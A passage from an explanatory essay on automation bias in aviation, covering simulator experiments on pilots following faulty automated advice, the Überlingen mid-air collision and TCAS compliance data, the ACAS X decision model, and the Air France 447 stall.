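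The pilots most likely to use these assistants may be the least able to notice such mistakes. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) tested a language-model guide for tasks such as setting waypoints before a flight. Two expert Black Hawk helicopter pilots interviewed for the paper thought experienced colleagues would not use the guide in routine flying, and saw more use for it in training novices. Schlichting and colleagues likewise expect the greatest benefit in general aviation (private and light-aircraft flying), where pilots typically have less training than airline crews.

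The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) has also tested an assistant called AIR-DA with pilots. It helps them follow instructions from air traffic control. The study covered three phases of flight and examined awareness, workload and decisions, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* reports that another European project, DARWIN, has tested a digital co-pilot on flights that had people aboard and included simulated emergencies. No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how often pilots accept wrong advice from a language model, so the best evidence still comes from older systems.

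### The engine fire that did not exist

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports an experiment in which pilots of airliners with electronic displays flew a simulator whose automation sometimes failed or gave false information. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. On one trip, the engine-warning system displayed a fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could show an engine fire. Those indicators did not support the message, yet virtually all the pilots shut the engine down.

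The pilots knew the right rule but did not follow it when they shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They did not defend the shutdown as caution, though one could, because a 747-400 can fly safely on three engines, an uncontrolled fire can destroy the aircraft, and pilots in a simulator expect emergencies.

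When the pilots explained their decisions, they also tended to remember seeing signs that they would have expected with a real fire but that had not been there. A pilot who remembers checking has little reason to check more carefully next time. Such false memories also weaken any study of AI assistants that relies on interviews, since pilots may not know how much they checked. Recordings of where they looked and which pages they opened would be better evidence.

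Mosier and colleagues also told some of the pilots that they would be accountable for their performance. This made no significant difference, but whether pilots felt accountable did matter. In an earlier paper, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, both students and commercial pilots who felt accountable verified more and made fewer errors. The direction of cause is unclear, because careful pilots may be more inclined to feel responsible. The findings suggest that describing an AI assistant with a statement such as "the pilot remains the decision-maker", as Kairos does, will not by itself make a pilot check its advice.

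More helpful equipment can also lead more pilots to take the same action. In another experiment that Aviation Today mentions, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose checklists sensed the state of the aircraft automatically. An assistant that reads the fault messages and writes its own guidance is more like the automatic checklists than the paper ones.

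### How much a good but imperfect aid helps

The engine fire was a single event, so it cannot show whether pilots would be better off without automated advice. An experiment in Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, gives better evidence. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Over eight trials of just over eight minutes each, 100 events needed attention. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. They knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

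The aid worked properly on 88 of the events. On six others it stayed silent when it should have spoken, and a student who missed one of these made an *omission error*. On the remaining six it gave a wrong directive, and a student who obeyed made a *commission error*. The average scores were as follows, with the unaided students' score in the third row worked out from their total:

| Type of event | With the aid | Without the aid |
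|---|---|---|
| Aid works properly (88) | 83.0 correct | 71.9 correct |
| Aid stays silent (6) | 3.6 noticed | 5.8 noticed |
| Aid gives a wrong directive (6) | 2.1 correct | 6.0 correct, with no directive to mislead them |
| Total (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid did better overall than those without it, but they obeyed 65% of its wrong directives. They also missed 41% of the events on which the aid was silent, while the students without it missed 3%. The aided students scored 88.7. Someone who pressed whatever button the aid named, without looking at a gauge, would have scored 88, so the students' own checking added almost nothing to the score.

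Those totals treat every mistake as equally bad. The aid gained the students 11.1 correct responses on ordinary events and cost them 2.2 through silence and 3.9 through wrong directives. It therefore stops being worth having if the errors it causes are worse than ordinary errors by a factor of more than

11.1 ÷ (2.2 + 3.9) ≈ 1.8

Shutting down a healthy engine in an aircraft could easily be more than 1.8 times as bad as reacting late to a gauge, but laboratory errors don't differ in this way because each is just a wrong or missing button press. An assistant's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its safety unless we also know what happens when it is wrong.

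### Why people go along with a machine

Aviation Today's account of this research lists several explanations. People prefer the easiest route to a decision, and they put in less effort when they share a task, even with a computer. They may also treat the computer as an authority cleverer than they are. Skitka's data fit the idea of shared responsibility best. Students who felt that the aid had taken over watching the gauges and map made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66), though this does not prove that the feeling caused the errors.

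Blind faith in the aid does not explain the results, because the students obeyed it even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they thought about 82% of its directives were correct, when the real figure was 94%.

Checking has also become mentally harder. In the early days of flying, pilots judged height and position by looking outside, and with experience could do so almost at a glance. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, argues that a pilot in a modern cockpit must instead check whether the displays agree with one another and with what should be happening. That takes deliberate, step-by-step analysis, because a simple display may hide a complicated system. Often the pilot can't settle the matter by looking out of the window. Deciding at a glance that the picture "looks right" works less well for displays than for the view outside, even for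 an experienced pilot.

Advice from a language model could be harder to check than an engine warning. A warning is a few words long, and the pilot can compare it with a gauge. A language model may produce a fluent paragraph that combines a correct gauge reading and a correct line from the manual with a wrong conclusion.

### Which remedies work

*AI in Civil Aviation*, by the international pilots' federation IFALPA, demands that an AI system present only options, never a fixed outcome, and show how it selected them and how confident it is. IFALPA represents pilots, and it gives no measurements to support these demands. DLR's study of AIR-DA aimed to find out how much pilots need to know about the AI before they trust it. Trust is not quite the right target, however, because the pilots in the false-fire experiment already trusted the system too much.

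Giving reasons for advice should help if they point the pilot to something he can check. In the simulator, "One of six indicators shows a fire" would have exposed the problem, while "The fire detector has signalled a fire" would have been true but useless. A model could also give a convincing reason for a wrong answer, which would do harm. No one has measured which effect is stronger in a cockpit.

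**Showing uncertainty.** General warnings seem too weak, because Skitka's students knew that the aid was fallible and still obeyed most of its wrong directives. Doubt may help a little. In her table, students who estimated that the aid gave more wrong directives obeyed fewer of them, although her text states the opposite. A confidence figure that changed with each piece of advice might help more, since it would show the pilot when to check more carefully. The figure would have to be low when the advice was wrong, or it would add to the pilot's false confidence. Schlichting and colleagues list live measures of confidence as future work.

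An assistant could ask the pilot what he thinks is wrong before it gives its own answer. He would then have to look at the instruments before its answer could influence him, and any disagreement would be visible to both. The idea is sensible, but no published study has tested it in a cockpit. Asking takes time, so it would suit a slow problem like the one on Flight 173 better than an imminent collision. Stating his view might also make a pilot who has already fixed on the wrong problem less willing to abandon it.

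**Requiring confirmation.** Here there is a direct test. In a second experiment, Skitka put 144 students into 48 crews of two and 48 crews of one and gave them a similar task with the same kind of aid. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive. The crews also received one of three kinds of training:

| Training | Wrong directives obeyed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They can check the directives | 3.84 |
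| They must check the directives | 3.31 |
| People tend to rely too much on such aids, and how to avoid the errors | 2.59 |

Only the last kind of training made a significant difference, cutting commission errors by about a third compared with the first. Neither the word "Verify" nor the order to check had a measurable effect. A second crew member, who could also watch the gauges, made no measurable difference either, so the usual remedy for one pilot's tunnel vision is not a reliable remedy for automation bias. With 48 crews in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit, and the participants were students, whose co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve. However, Skitka notes that a related simulation with two-pilot crews found the bias too.

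Nothing in the experiment reduced omission errors. People have a chance to check a wrong directive when it appears, but nothing prompts them to look for one that is missing. This matters for language models because they tend to leave out steps. A pilot reading five correct steps has no cue that the handbook lists six, and would find the missing one only by opening the handbook, which the assistant was supposed to make unnecessary.

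The failure of the "Verify" prompt also shows how confirmation can become a reflex. The prompt was the same whether the directive was right or wrong, so pilots couldn't use it to tell when to be careful. Checking took effort every time and usually found nothing. Saying "Authorize" to Merlin could also become a reflex, and more easily as the system improves. If Merlin misinterprets one instruction in a thousand, saying "Authorize" without checking will work 999 times for every time the pilot should withhold it.

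A better confirmation would require something the pilot can supply only by looking or listening. He might have to name a second sign of fire before shutting down an engine, or repeat a heading he heard over the radio before the software displays it. Skitka's experiments tested neither method. Both would slow the pilot down, so designers would have to keep them for actions that are hard to reverse and can wait a few seconds.

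## The Überlingen collision and collision warnings that pilots must obey

A pilot has about half a minute to respond to a collision warning, including any time spent checking it, whereas a pilot with a suspected fuel leak may have several minutes to question an assistant's advice. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) for this emergency, and pilots must now follow its instructions even when an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite. The rules were less clear on 1 July 2002, when two aircraft collided over the German town of Überlingen after one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed a controller. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died.

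### How TCAS works

Aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that replies automatically when another radio interrogates it. TCAS interrogates the transponders around it. The delay before each reply gives the other aircraft's distance, a directional antenna gives its bearing, and the reply itself contains its altitude. From a series of replies the computer works out how fast the two aircraft are closing, and every second it recalculates the time left until they are closest:

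time ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

The aircraft over Überlingen were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 718 knots when TCAS issued its first orders, so the time left was

7.11 ÷ 718 × 3,600 ≈ 36 seconds

At their altitude, TCAS gives two alerts. About 48 seconds before the closest approach, a *traffic advisory* ("traffic, traffic") tells the pilots to look for the other aircraft and be ready. At about 35 seconds, if the aircraft seem likely to pass too close vertically, a *resolution advisory* orders a manoeuvre, such as "climb, climb". TCAS orders only vertical manoeuvres. According to the FAA, it aims for a vertical gap of 300 to 700 feet. If either climbing or descending would achieve this, it picks the one that avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude.

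If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate through their transponders so that one crew receives an order to climb and the other an order to descend. Each crew sees only its own order.

The system is designed for a pilot who reacts within five seconds and then changes the vertical speed gently, at about a quarter of a g, to 1,500 feet a minute. Over 35 seconds this moves the aircraft about 700 feet. If only one crew obeys its warning, that can therefore be enough to avoid a collision when the other aircraft stays level, but not when it climbs or descends in the same direction.

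### The last two minutes

The German accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the collision in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels. A Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people aboard was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were at 36,000 feet on a dark, clear night, and a single controller in Zurich was handling them.

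A second controller was on duty but had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. The remaining controller was working at two screens with separate radio frequencies and had to guide a delayed Airbus into Friedrichshafen. Technicians were modifying the radar system that night, and their work had disabled the visual warning of conflicts between aircraft and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres.

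This is what the people involved knew as the aircraft converged:

| Seconds before collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134 | No sign that the pilots have noticed the Tupolev | Crew notice the 757 on the TCAS display, about 27 nautical miles away | Has not noticed the conflict |
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic"; the copilot has left his seat for the lavatory | "Traffic, traffic"; the crew already know the 757 is at their height | Still has not intervened |
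| 43 | Flying level | Hears the controller's order to descend | Orders the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | "Descend, descend"; the captain obeys within about two seconds | "Climb, climb"; the pilot flying has just begun to descend | Does not know about either TCAS order |
| 29 | Descending | Hears a second order to descend and acknowledges it | Repeats the order because the crew had not replied |
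| 22 | "Increase descent"; the captain obeys | Descending at about 1,900 feet a minute | Unaware that the 757 is descending |
| 13 | Reports a "TCAS descent" by radio | Still descending | Does not hear the report |
| 8 | Still descending | "Increase climb"; a copilot says: "It says 'climb'!" | Unaware of the order |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. Either instruction alone could have prevented the collision. If the 757 had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet beneath it. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the 757 would have passed several hundred feet beneath it. The controller's order was late, but it was fatal only because TCAS also ordered the 757 to descend.

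Controllers in Karlsruhe had seen the danger earlier, when an alarm warned them of the conflict 128 seconds before the collision. They called Zurich eleven times and could not get through. They had ample time to broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency but did not, because under their rules they had no authority to do so before coordinating with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach. In Zurich, an alarm sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.

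### Why the Tupolev crew followed the controller

The controller ordered the Tupolev's crew to descend seven seconds before they received the TCAS command to climb. They had been watching the 757 for over a minute and probably expected to have to avoid it. When the TCAS command came, the pilot flying was already pushing the nose down. The controller then repeated his order and told them about traffic at 36,000 feet, which made descending seem safer. He also said the 757 was to their right when it was to their left, so the instructor in the right-hand seat searched the wrong part of the sky.

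The BFU considered the instructor the pilot in command, although the airline's documents gave that role to the pilot he was supervising. When a copilot sitting behind them, who had no official job on the flight, reported "It says 'climb'", the instructor answered, "He is guiding us down." The copilot asked "Descend?", and the controller's second order ended the discussion. Like the crew of Flight 173, the copilot gave his superiors the vital information without recommending what to do.

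This was the reverse of automation bias, since the crew followed a mistaken controller instead of a correct TCAS instruction. They had little experience that might have taught them to trust TCAS, which Russia did not require on its own aircraft. They had passed a course on it, but none had practised with it in a simulator. Russian rules also required a pilot who saw another aircraft to his left at the same height to descend. That may have made the controller's order seem natural, though German rules applied over Überlingen and the BFU thought rights of way had no practical significance in the accident.

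The documents available to pilots did not settle the matter either:

| Document in force in July 2002 | What it told pilots |
|---|---|
| Operating procedures of ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency | TCAS assists pilots, who keep full authority to choose how to resolve a conflict |
| Guidance attached to ICAO's Annex 10 | Pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS order |
| Training leaflet from Europe's joint aviation authorities (1998) | If TCAS and a controller conflict, the pilot should follow TCAS |
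| TCAS manufacturer's guide | TCAS is a backup to air traffic control, but pilots must follow its orders unless they invoke emergency authority |
| Tupolev operations manual | Looking out and obeying controllers are the most important means of avoiding collisions; manoeuvring against a TCAS order is prohibited |

A Tupolev pilot who had read his manual carefully would have learned that he should not descend, but also that controllers' instructions took priority. A table in the same manual described the response to "climb, climb" as a recommendation. The BFU named these incomplete and partly contradictory rules as a systemic cause of the accident.

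### The rule that replaced them

ICAO now gives the TCAS order precedence over a controller's instruction. According to OPSGROUP, an information service for flight crews, pilots must follow the order unless a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall, makes that unsafe. TCAS remains an adviser in the sense used here because the pilot still moves the controls, but the pilot may no longer choose to follow the controller instead.

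The main argument for this rule is that it coordinates the two crews. If both obey TCAS, they will move apart, because their computers coordinate the directions. If each crew decides for itself whether to follow TCAS or the controller, both may make a sensible choice and still descend together. A controller could also coordinate the crews, but he has to notice the conflict first and then speak to them one at a time. In 2002 he also had no automatic way of learning the TCAS instructions. The BFU noted that the equipment could send this information to the ground, but nobody had activated the link.

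TCAS cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off, and it may order a manoeuvre against an aircraft that the pilot can see will pass safely. Pilots must obey even then, despite some unneeded manoeuvres, because their estimates by eye can be badly wrong. The BFU concluded that neither crew over Überlingen could have judged the other's height or flight path at night well enough to choose a manoeuvre until it was too late.

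Engineers also changed the collision-warning software. In a "vertical chase", both aircraft climb or descend together, so the software has to reverse one crew's order. Version 7, which both aircraft at Überlingen carried, could do this but did not in the 36 seconds before the collision. Version 7.1 improved the reversal logic, according to the FAA, and replaced the vague order "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off".

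### How often pilots obey

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) measured how often pilots obeyed TCAS orders, for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. It examined 1,176 first orders that lasted at least eight seconds, taken from a year of radar recordings covering more than nine million flight hours in the busiest European airspace. A strict method compared the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed TCAS had ordered. A second method allowed the pilot five seconds to react and a normal rate of acceleration.

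| Responses after eight seconds | Followed (%) | Too weak (%) | None (%) | Opposite (%) | Excessive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict method | 38 | 24, including no response | Not separate | 34 | 5 |
| Allowing for reaction time | 55 | 31 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Allowing for reaction time, climb and descend orders only | 31 | 39 | 23 | 3 | 3 |

The 34% in the first row has had the most attention. OPSGROUP reported that a third of the aircraft "even manoeuvred in the wrong direction", and the study's own summary for pilots, by Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's going on up there?*, also used the strict figures. The number is misleading. About two-thirds of the orders were to level off, and pilots typically received them while climbing or descending at more than 2,100 feet a minute. Suppose that a pilot climbing at 2,100 feet a minute responds exactly as the designers assume. After five seconds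 he begins to level off, losing about 483 feet a minute of climb each second, so after eight seconds the aircraft is still climbing at

2,100 − 3 × 483 ≈ 650 feet a minute

The strict method can count this pilot as flying the wrong way. Once the method allows for reaction time, opposite responses almost disappear.

The last row of the table is more worrying, because it covers orders to climb or descend, the kind that the crews over Überlingen received. Pilots properly followed fewer than a third of these orders within eight seconds and showed no measurable response to almost a quarter. Compliance was lowest in level flight, where pilots followed only 2 of 38 orders. Overall compliance was not much better at twelve seconds.

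Even the more generous method may underrate pilots who respond correctly. The BFU judged that the 757's crew at Überlingen reacted correctly, but eight seconds after the order their TCAS data showed a descent of 377 feet a minute, which the method would classify as weak. At twelve seconds their descent rate was 1,222 feet a minute, just above the 1,200 needed to count as following the order. Radar data add further delays and errors. Michalski and Drozdowski suggest checking the results against onboard recordings, but these are generally unavailable for commercial and legal reasons.

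Weak responses matter because they leave less vertical distance between the aircraft. In the few close encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski could compare, pilots who followed a climb order passed an average of 625 feet above or below the other aircraft, compared with 297 feet for those who did not respond. One aircraft in the second group missed by only 24 feet vertically, though the two may have been up to a nautical mile apart horizontally. The first group had only two cases, so the averages show only that the difference was in the expected direction.

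### Why pilots still deviate

The radar study did not investigate why pilots failed to follow orders. Some may ignore an order because they can see the other aircraft, which is easier at low altitude, where closing speeds are lower. This common explanation doesn't account for the whole pattern, since compliance was also poor at high altitude. When ordered to level off, some pilots may continue to the altitude the controller has already assigned them, expecting to level off there anyway. TCAS doesn't take that altitude into account and responds only to the rate at which the aircraft are converging.

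Lack of training is another likely cause. In *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots reported practising rarer orders, such as one to climb through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time. About 5% of the pilots who had failed to follow an order had received no TCAS training in the previous five years. Pritchett and Fleming (2013) tested several remedies in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*. Pilots complied for 96.6% of an order's duration on average, but fully in only 68% of runs. A training programme helped, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

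Sometimes pilots never receive an order. Michalski and Drozdowski found that, over 14 days, about 0.6% of airline flights were using a mode that gives traffic advisories but no orders. In most of these cases, the crew had apparently selected the mode by mistake. Another 1.4% of flights had no working TCAS.

### Letting the autopilot fly the order

Airbus has automated the response. 50SkyShades' *risks from in flight pilot error persist*, a reposted press report, states that Airbus fitted the function to the A380 and A350 partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly. If the autopilot is engaged, it flies the climb or descent that TCAS orders; otherwise, the flight director shows the pilot how to fly it. Airbus also offers a function that reduces TCAS orders in busy airspace. It slows an aircraft's climb or descent near its assigned altitude, so that TCAS is less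 likely to predict a collision.

The automatic response goes further than an ordinary autopilot because TCAS sets the target instead of the pilot. The pilot still has authority over the controls and can disconnect the automatic response to fly by hand.

There are good reasons to leave the pilot that option. A TCAS order has lower priority than a terrain warning, and following it could stall an aircraft that is already slow. TCAS may also give a bad order if another aircraft's transponder is off or reports the wrong altitude. The aircraft the BFU described each carried one TCAS computer with no backup, and airlines could fly them for up to ten days with that computer out of service. A system that the pilot could not override would need much stronger protection against a single fault.

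The option to disconnect also limits what automation could have done for the Tupolev. TCAS ordered a climb in the same second that the pilot switched off the autopilot's control of pitch to obey the controller. The Airbus function would have shown him guidance to climb, but he could have ignored it as he ignored the spoken order. The function would be more useful to a crew who had not yet reacted, because the aircraft would start the manoeuvre without them.

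Pritchett and Fleming found that an automatic response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with orders to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. They don't explain why in their summary. Pilots may have intervened because such an order looks dangerous, as the aircraft moves towards the other one's altitude before moving away from it. If so, training would have to cover when to leave the automation alone as well as how to fly the manoeuvre.

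### ACAS X: putting a price on alerts

TCAS follows rules and thresholds that engineers wrote by hand and have had to revise as unexpected encounters exposed weaknesses. The FAA worked with MIT Lincoln Laboratory and others to develop the intended successor, ACAS X. Its engineers instead specify how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer calculates the best advice for every situation.

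The method is a *Markov decision process*. It describes an encounter as a series of states. Each state contains the aircraft's relative height, their vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and the current order, if any. An action, such as "climb" or no order, changes the chances of reaching each possible next state. A collision has a very high cost. An alert has a small one, because it disturbs the flight and too many alerts teach pilots to ignore them. Reversing an order has a cost too, since the pilot must undo a manoeuvre. The computer chooses the action with the lowest expected total cost:

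J(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · J(s′) ]

Here s is the present state, a is an action, and C(s, a) is the immediate cost of taking that action. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and J(s′) is the lowest expected cost from that state onwards. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach, where the outcome is known, and works backwards. It does this before the system is used in flight, and stores the results in a lookup table. In the air, the equipment estimates the present state and looks up the cost of each available action. Because its sensors are imperfect, it averages the costs over the states that the aircraft might be in.

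An example with invented numbers shows how strongly the system's decision depends on the penalty assigned to an alert. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a collision and A for an alert. Another aircraft is climbing towards ours and has a 90% chance of levelling off safely below. The system can order us to climb now, which reduces the chance of collision to 0.05%, or it can wait. If it waits and the other aircraft keeps climbing, the chance of collision is 2% with a late order and 20% with no order.

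- Climb now: 0.0005 × 10,000 + A = 5 + A
- Wait, and order a climb only if the other aircraft keeps coming: 0.1 × (0.02 × 10,000 + A) = 20 + 0.1A

| Cost of an alert | Expected cost of climbing now | Expected cost of waiting | Best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 21 | Climb now |
| 50 | 55 | 25 | Wait |

The advice changes when A is about 17. Above that, the system gives 90% fewer alerts, but the chance of a collision in this encounter rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500. If A were above 1,800, the system would give no alert even if the other aircraft kept climbing. ACAS X requires engineers to quantify this trade-off between needless alerts and missed collisions.

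The same calculation handles a vertical chase without a special rule. Suppose our crew has an order to descend, but the other aircraft is also descending. If keeping the order leaves a 30% chance of collision, its expected cost is 3,000. If reversing it to a climb leaves a 5% chance, the expected cost is 500 plus the cost of the reversal. The system will therefore reverse the order unless the reversal costs more than 2,500.

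If the model behind the table assumes that pilots respond promptly, but many respond weakly or not at all, the system may wait too long before alerting. Designers can include slow and missing responses in the probabilities, which is one reason to measure compliance accurately. They cannot calculate how heavily to penalize a needless alert in the same way, because that depends partly on how much disruption pilots and airlines will accept.

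In 2018, standards bodies in the United States and Europe published a common specification for manufacturers of ACAS Xa, the airliner version. It is unclear how many airliners now use ACAS Xa. European rules still required TCAS II version 7.1 when Michalski and Drozdowski published their study in 2022.

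## Air France 447: automation that handed control back

On 1 June 2009, false speed readings caused the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 to disconnect over the Atlantic, amid a burst of alarms, none of which indicated the cause to the two copilots at the controls. The Airbus A330, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was still flyable, and the false readings cleared within about a minute, but the crew stalled the plane. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard. The BEA, France's accident investigation agency, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), using recorders recovered from the seabed two years after the crash.

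### Ice in the speed probes

An airliner calculates its airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air, which it measures with forward-facing tubes called Pitot probes. The A330 has three heated probes. In some high clouds, ice crystals enter a probe faster than the heater can clear them. The measured pressure falls, so the indicated speed falls too, usually for a minute or two.

The flight control computers normally use the middle of the three airspeed readings. If one differs too much from the others, they reject it and average the other two, and if those disagree, they reject them as well. The computers also check for sudden drops in speed, such as those caused by several probes icing over. At 02:10:05, the autopilot disconnected and monitoring of this kind switched the aircraft to *alternate law*, a backup set of control rules without the usual limit on angle of attack. The stick still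 controlled pitch almost normally, but in roll it now moved the control surfaces directly.

The autothrust followed a few seconds later. It left the engines at a fan speed of 84%, when level flight needed about 95%.

The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes earlier. He had implicitly made the pilot flying his deputy, although the pilot monitoring had more flying hours (6,547 compared with 2,936).

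### From disconnection to impact

| Time | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects; aircraft rolls right | Pilot flying: "I have the controls"; he pulls the nose up |
| 02:10:10 | Stall warning sounds twice, for less than a second each time | Pilot monitoring: "What is that?" |
| 02:10:16 | Nose rising towards 11 degrees | Pilot monitoring: "we've lost the speeds" |
| 02:10:25–36 | Climbing to about 37,000 feet, from 35,000 | Pilot monitoring asks several times for a descent; pilot flying lowers the nose, but not enough |
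| 02:10:51 | Continuous stall warning begins | Pilot flying selects maximum thrust and pulls the nose up |
| About 02:11:06 | All three speeds agree again, at 185 knots; altitude peaks at about 38,000 feet | Pilot flying keeps pulling |
| 02:11:37 | Rolling left | Pilot monitoring takes control; pilot flying takes it back without saying so |
| 02:11:45 | Stall warning stops; aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | Captain has just returned |
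| About 02:12:17 | Stall warning returns | Pilot flying has lowered the nose |
| 02:14:28 | Hits the sea with the nose 16 degrees up | |

The climb slowed the aircraft. In cruise, only about 1.5 degrees separated its normal angle of attack from the angle that sets off the stall warning. At that altitude each degree corresponds to about 25 knots, so the margin was roughly 40 knots, and by 02:10:36 the aircraft had lost about 50.

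The automatic trim then made the pilot's error harder to undo. As he kept pulling back, it moved the horizontal stabiliser from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute, and the stabiliser stayed there until impact.

### A warning that returned when the nose came down

The A330's stall warning sounds when the angle of attack passes a threshold, which is low in fast cruise and rises to about 10 degrees at low speed. The first two warnings were genuine, because the pilot's pull in turbulence had taken the angle past the cruise threshold. But the iced probes then gave falsely low speeds, which raised the threshold and cut the warnings short, making them easy to dismiss as a glitch. BEA calculated that the warning should have lasted until about 02:10:15 and then sounded again for two seconds.

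A different piece of logic silenced the later warning. When all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, because the sensors need enough airflow to work, and without valid readings the warning cannot sound. By 02:11:45 the angle of attack was above 40 degrees. Air was striking the forward-facing probes from well below, so they measured much less than the aircraft's true speed. Just before impact, the aircraft was moving forward at 107 knots and falling at 10,912 feet a minute, or about 108 knots. Ignoring wind, its speed was

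√(107² + 108²) ≈ 152 knots

When the pilot flying finally took the right action and lowered the nose, the angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid and the warning resumed. It restarted ten times after 02:11:45, and two of those restarts coincided with the pilot pulling the nose up. He may have been reacting to the sound, though this is hard to prove. BEA is more confident that the stopping and starting confused the captain, who had not seen how the aircraft got into the stall.

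An A330 cannot fly at 60 knots, so a reading that low at 35,000 feet means that the probes have failed or the aircraft has stalled. Neither is a good reason to silence the stall warning. The computers could have kept it on until reliable data showed a recovery. According to Flying's *the final chapter*, the investigators recommended a review of how stall warnings work at very low airspeeds.

### Did the flight director tell him to climb?

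The flight director needs at least two valid airspeeds, so its steering bars disappeared when the probes iced up. But the system stayed switched on, and the bars came back automatically whenever two speeds agreed for about a second. They came back in a mode that holds a rate of climb or descent. At 02:10:26 the target was a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, about the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing. The flight director had apparently taken its target from the pilot's mistaken climb.

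From 02:10:47 the flight director's target was a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. As the aircraft slowed, the nose had to keep rising to hold that rate. BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to follow the flight director bars, since he kept the nose close to them and on average slightly above. The bars could have led him towards a pitch of about 12.5 degrees, the same figure as in the stall procedure for take-off. An overloaded pilot could have taken the match as confirmation that he was doing the right thing.

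The evidence for this is circumstantial, because he never mentioned the bars. The bars also cannot explain his first hard pull, which came before they indicated a climb.

The computers handled the returning speed data inconsistently. From 02:10:46, five seconds before the continuous stall warning, two of the three speeds were valid again. This brought back the flight director, but the flight control computers stayed in alternate law to the end. The automation had therefore resumed advising the pilot without restoring the protection that would have limited the harm from bad advice. There was reason to be cautious about restoring the protection, because in two similar incidents crews re-engaged the autopilot when two speeds agreed and both were wrong. The same reason applies to the flight director. Under Airbus's procedure for unreliable speeds, crews were supposed to switch it off, but these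 pilots did not.

### Startle, and thirteen crews who coped

*Startle*, the involuntary reaction to a sudden, intense event, can briefly disrupt a person's movements and thinking. BEA attributed the pilot's first excessive inputs to startle and a lack of practice at flying by hand at high altitude. This is an abrupt form of the out-of-the-loop problem. The computers use speed to correct the altitude reading, so when the probes iced up, the displayed altitude dropped by about 300 feet. The pilot may have pulled up partly to recover height that the aircraft had not lost.

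A similar incident suggests that other pilots may react as he did. In November 2003, at least two probes iced up on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM. Both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the stick would go, and then pushed hard when the stall warning sounded. Over four minutes, the load on the aircraft swung between 1.96 g and −0.26 g. Its altitude varied by less than 600 feet, and it recovered.

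Startle is a weaker explanation for what the pilot of Flight 447 did over the next minute. BEA could not determine why he kept the nose up. He may have been absorbed in moving the stick from side to side to level the wings. Before the autopilot disconnected, he had also wanted to climb out of the cloud. He may have feared flying too fast as well. The aircraft's warning screen showed a maximum speed but no minimum, and he later said, "I have the impression we have speed."

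BEA also examined 13 other cases in which A330s or A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise:

| What happened | Cases out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Autopilot disconnected by itself | 13 |
| Crew later regained autopilot and autothrust | 13 |
| Stall warning sounded | 9 |
| Crew did not identify unreliable speed as the problem | 4 |
| Records or crew accounts showed use of the prescribed procedure | 0 |

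Apart from some deliberate descents, these aircraft stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude. The crews survived the abrupt handover without following the procedure meant to make it safe. They mostly held a cruise attitude or descended. But the design was safe only if pilots acted sensibly while they worked out what had gone wrong, and a crew would eventually fail to do so.

The pilot monitoring might have broken the sequence. He noticed the climb and told his colleague to descend, but he gave no target such as a pitch angle. After a partial correction, he went back to diagnosing the fault. From his seat, he also could not easily see how far the pilot flying was pulling back on the other sidestick.

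### Did the crew miss the alarm or disbelieve it?

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and no one mentioned it. During the preceding 46 seconds, another alarm, a chord that signals a departure from the selected altitude, had sounded for 34 seconds. *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* lists two usual explanations for unanswered alarms. Frequent false alarms teach pilots to distrust them, and a harsh noise raises stress, so pilots try to silence it before they think about what it means. The paper adds a third explanation, *inattentional deafness*, in which a demanding task leaves a person with too little attention to notice a sound.

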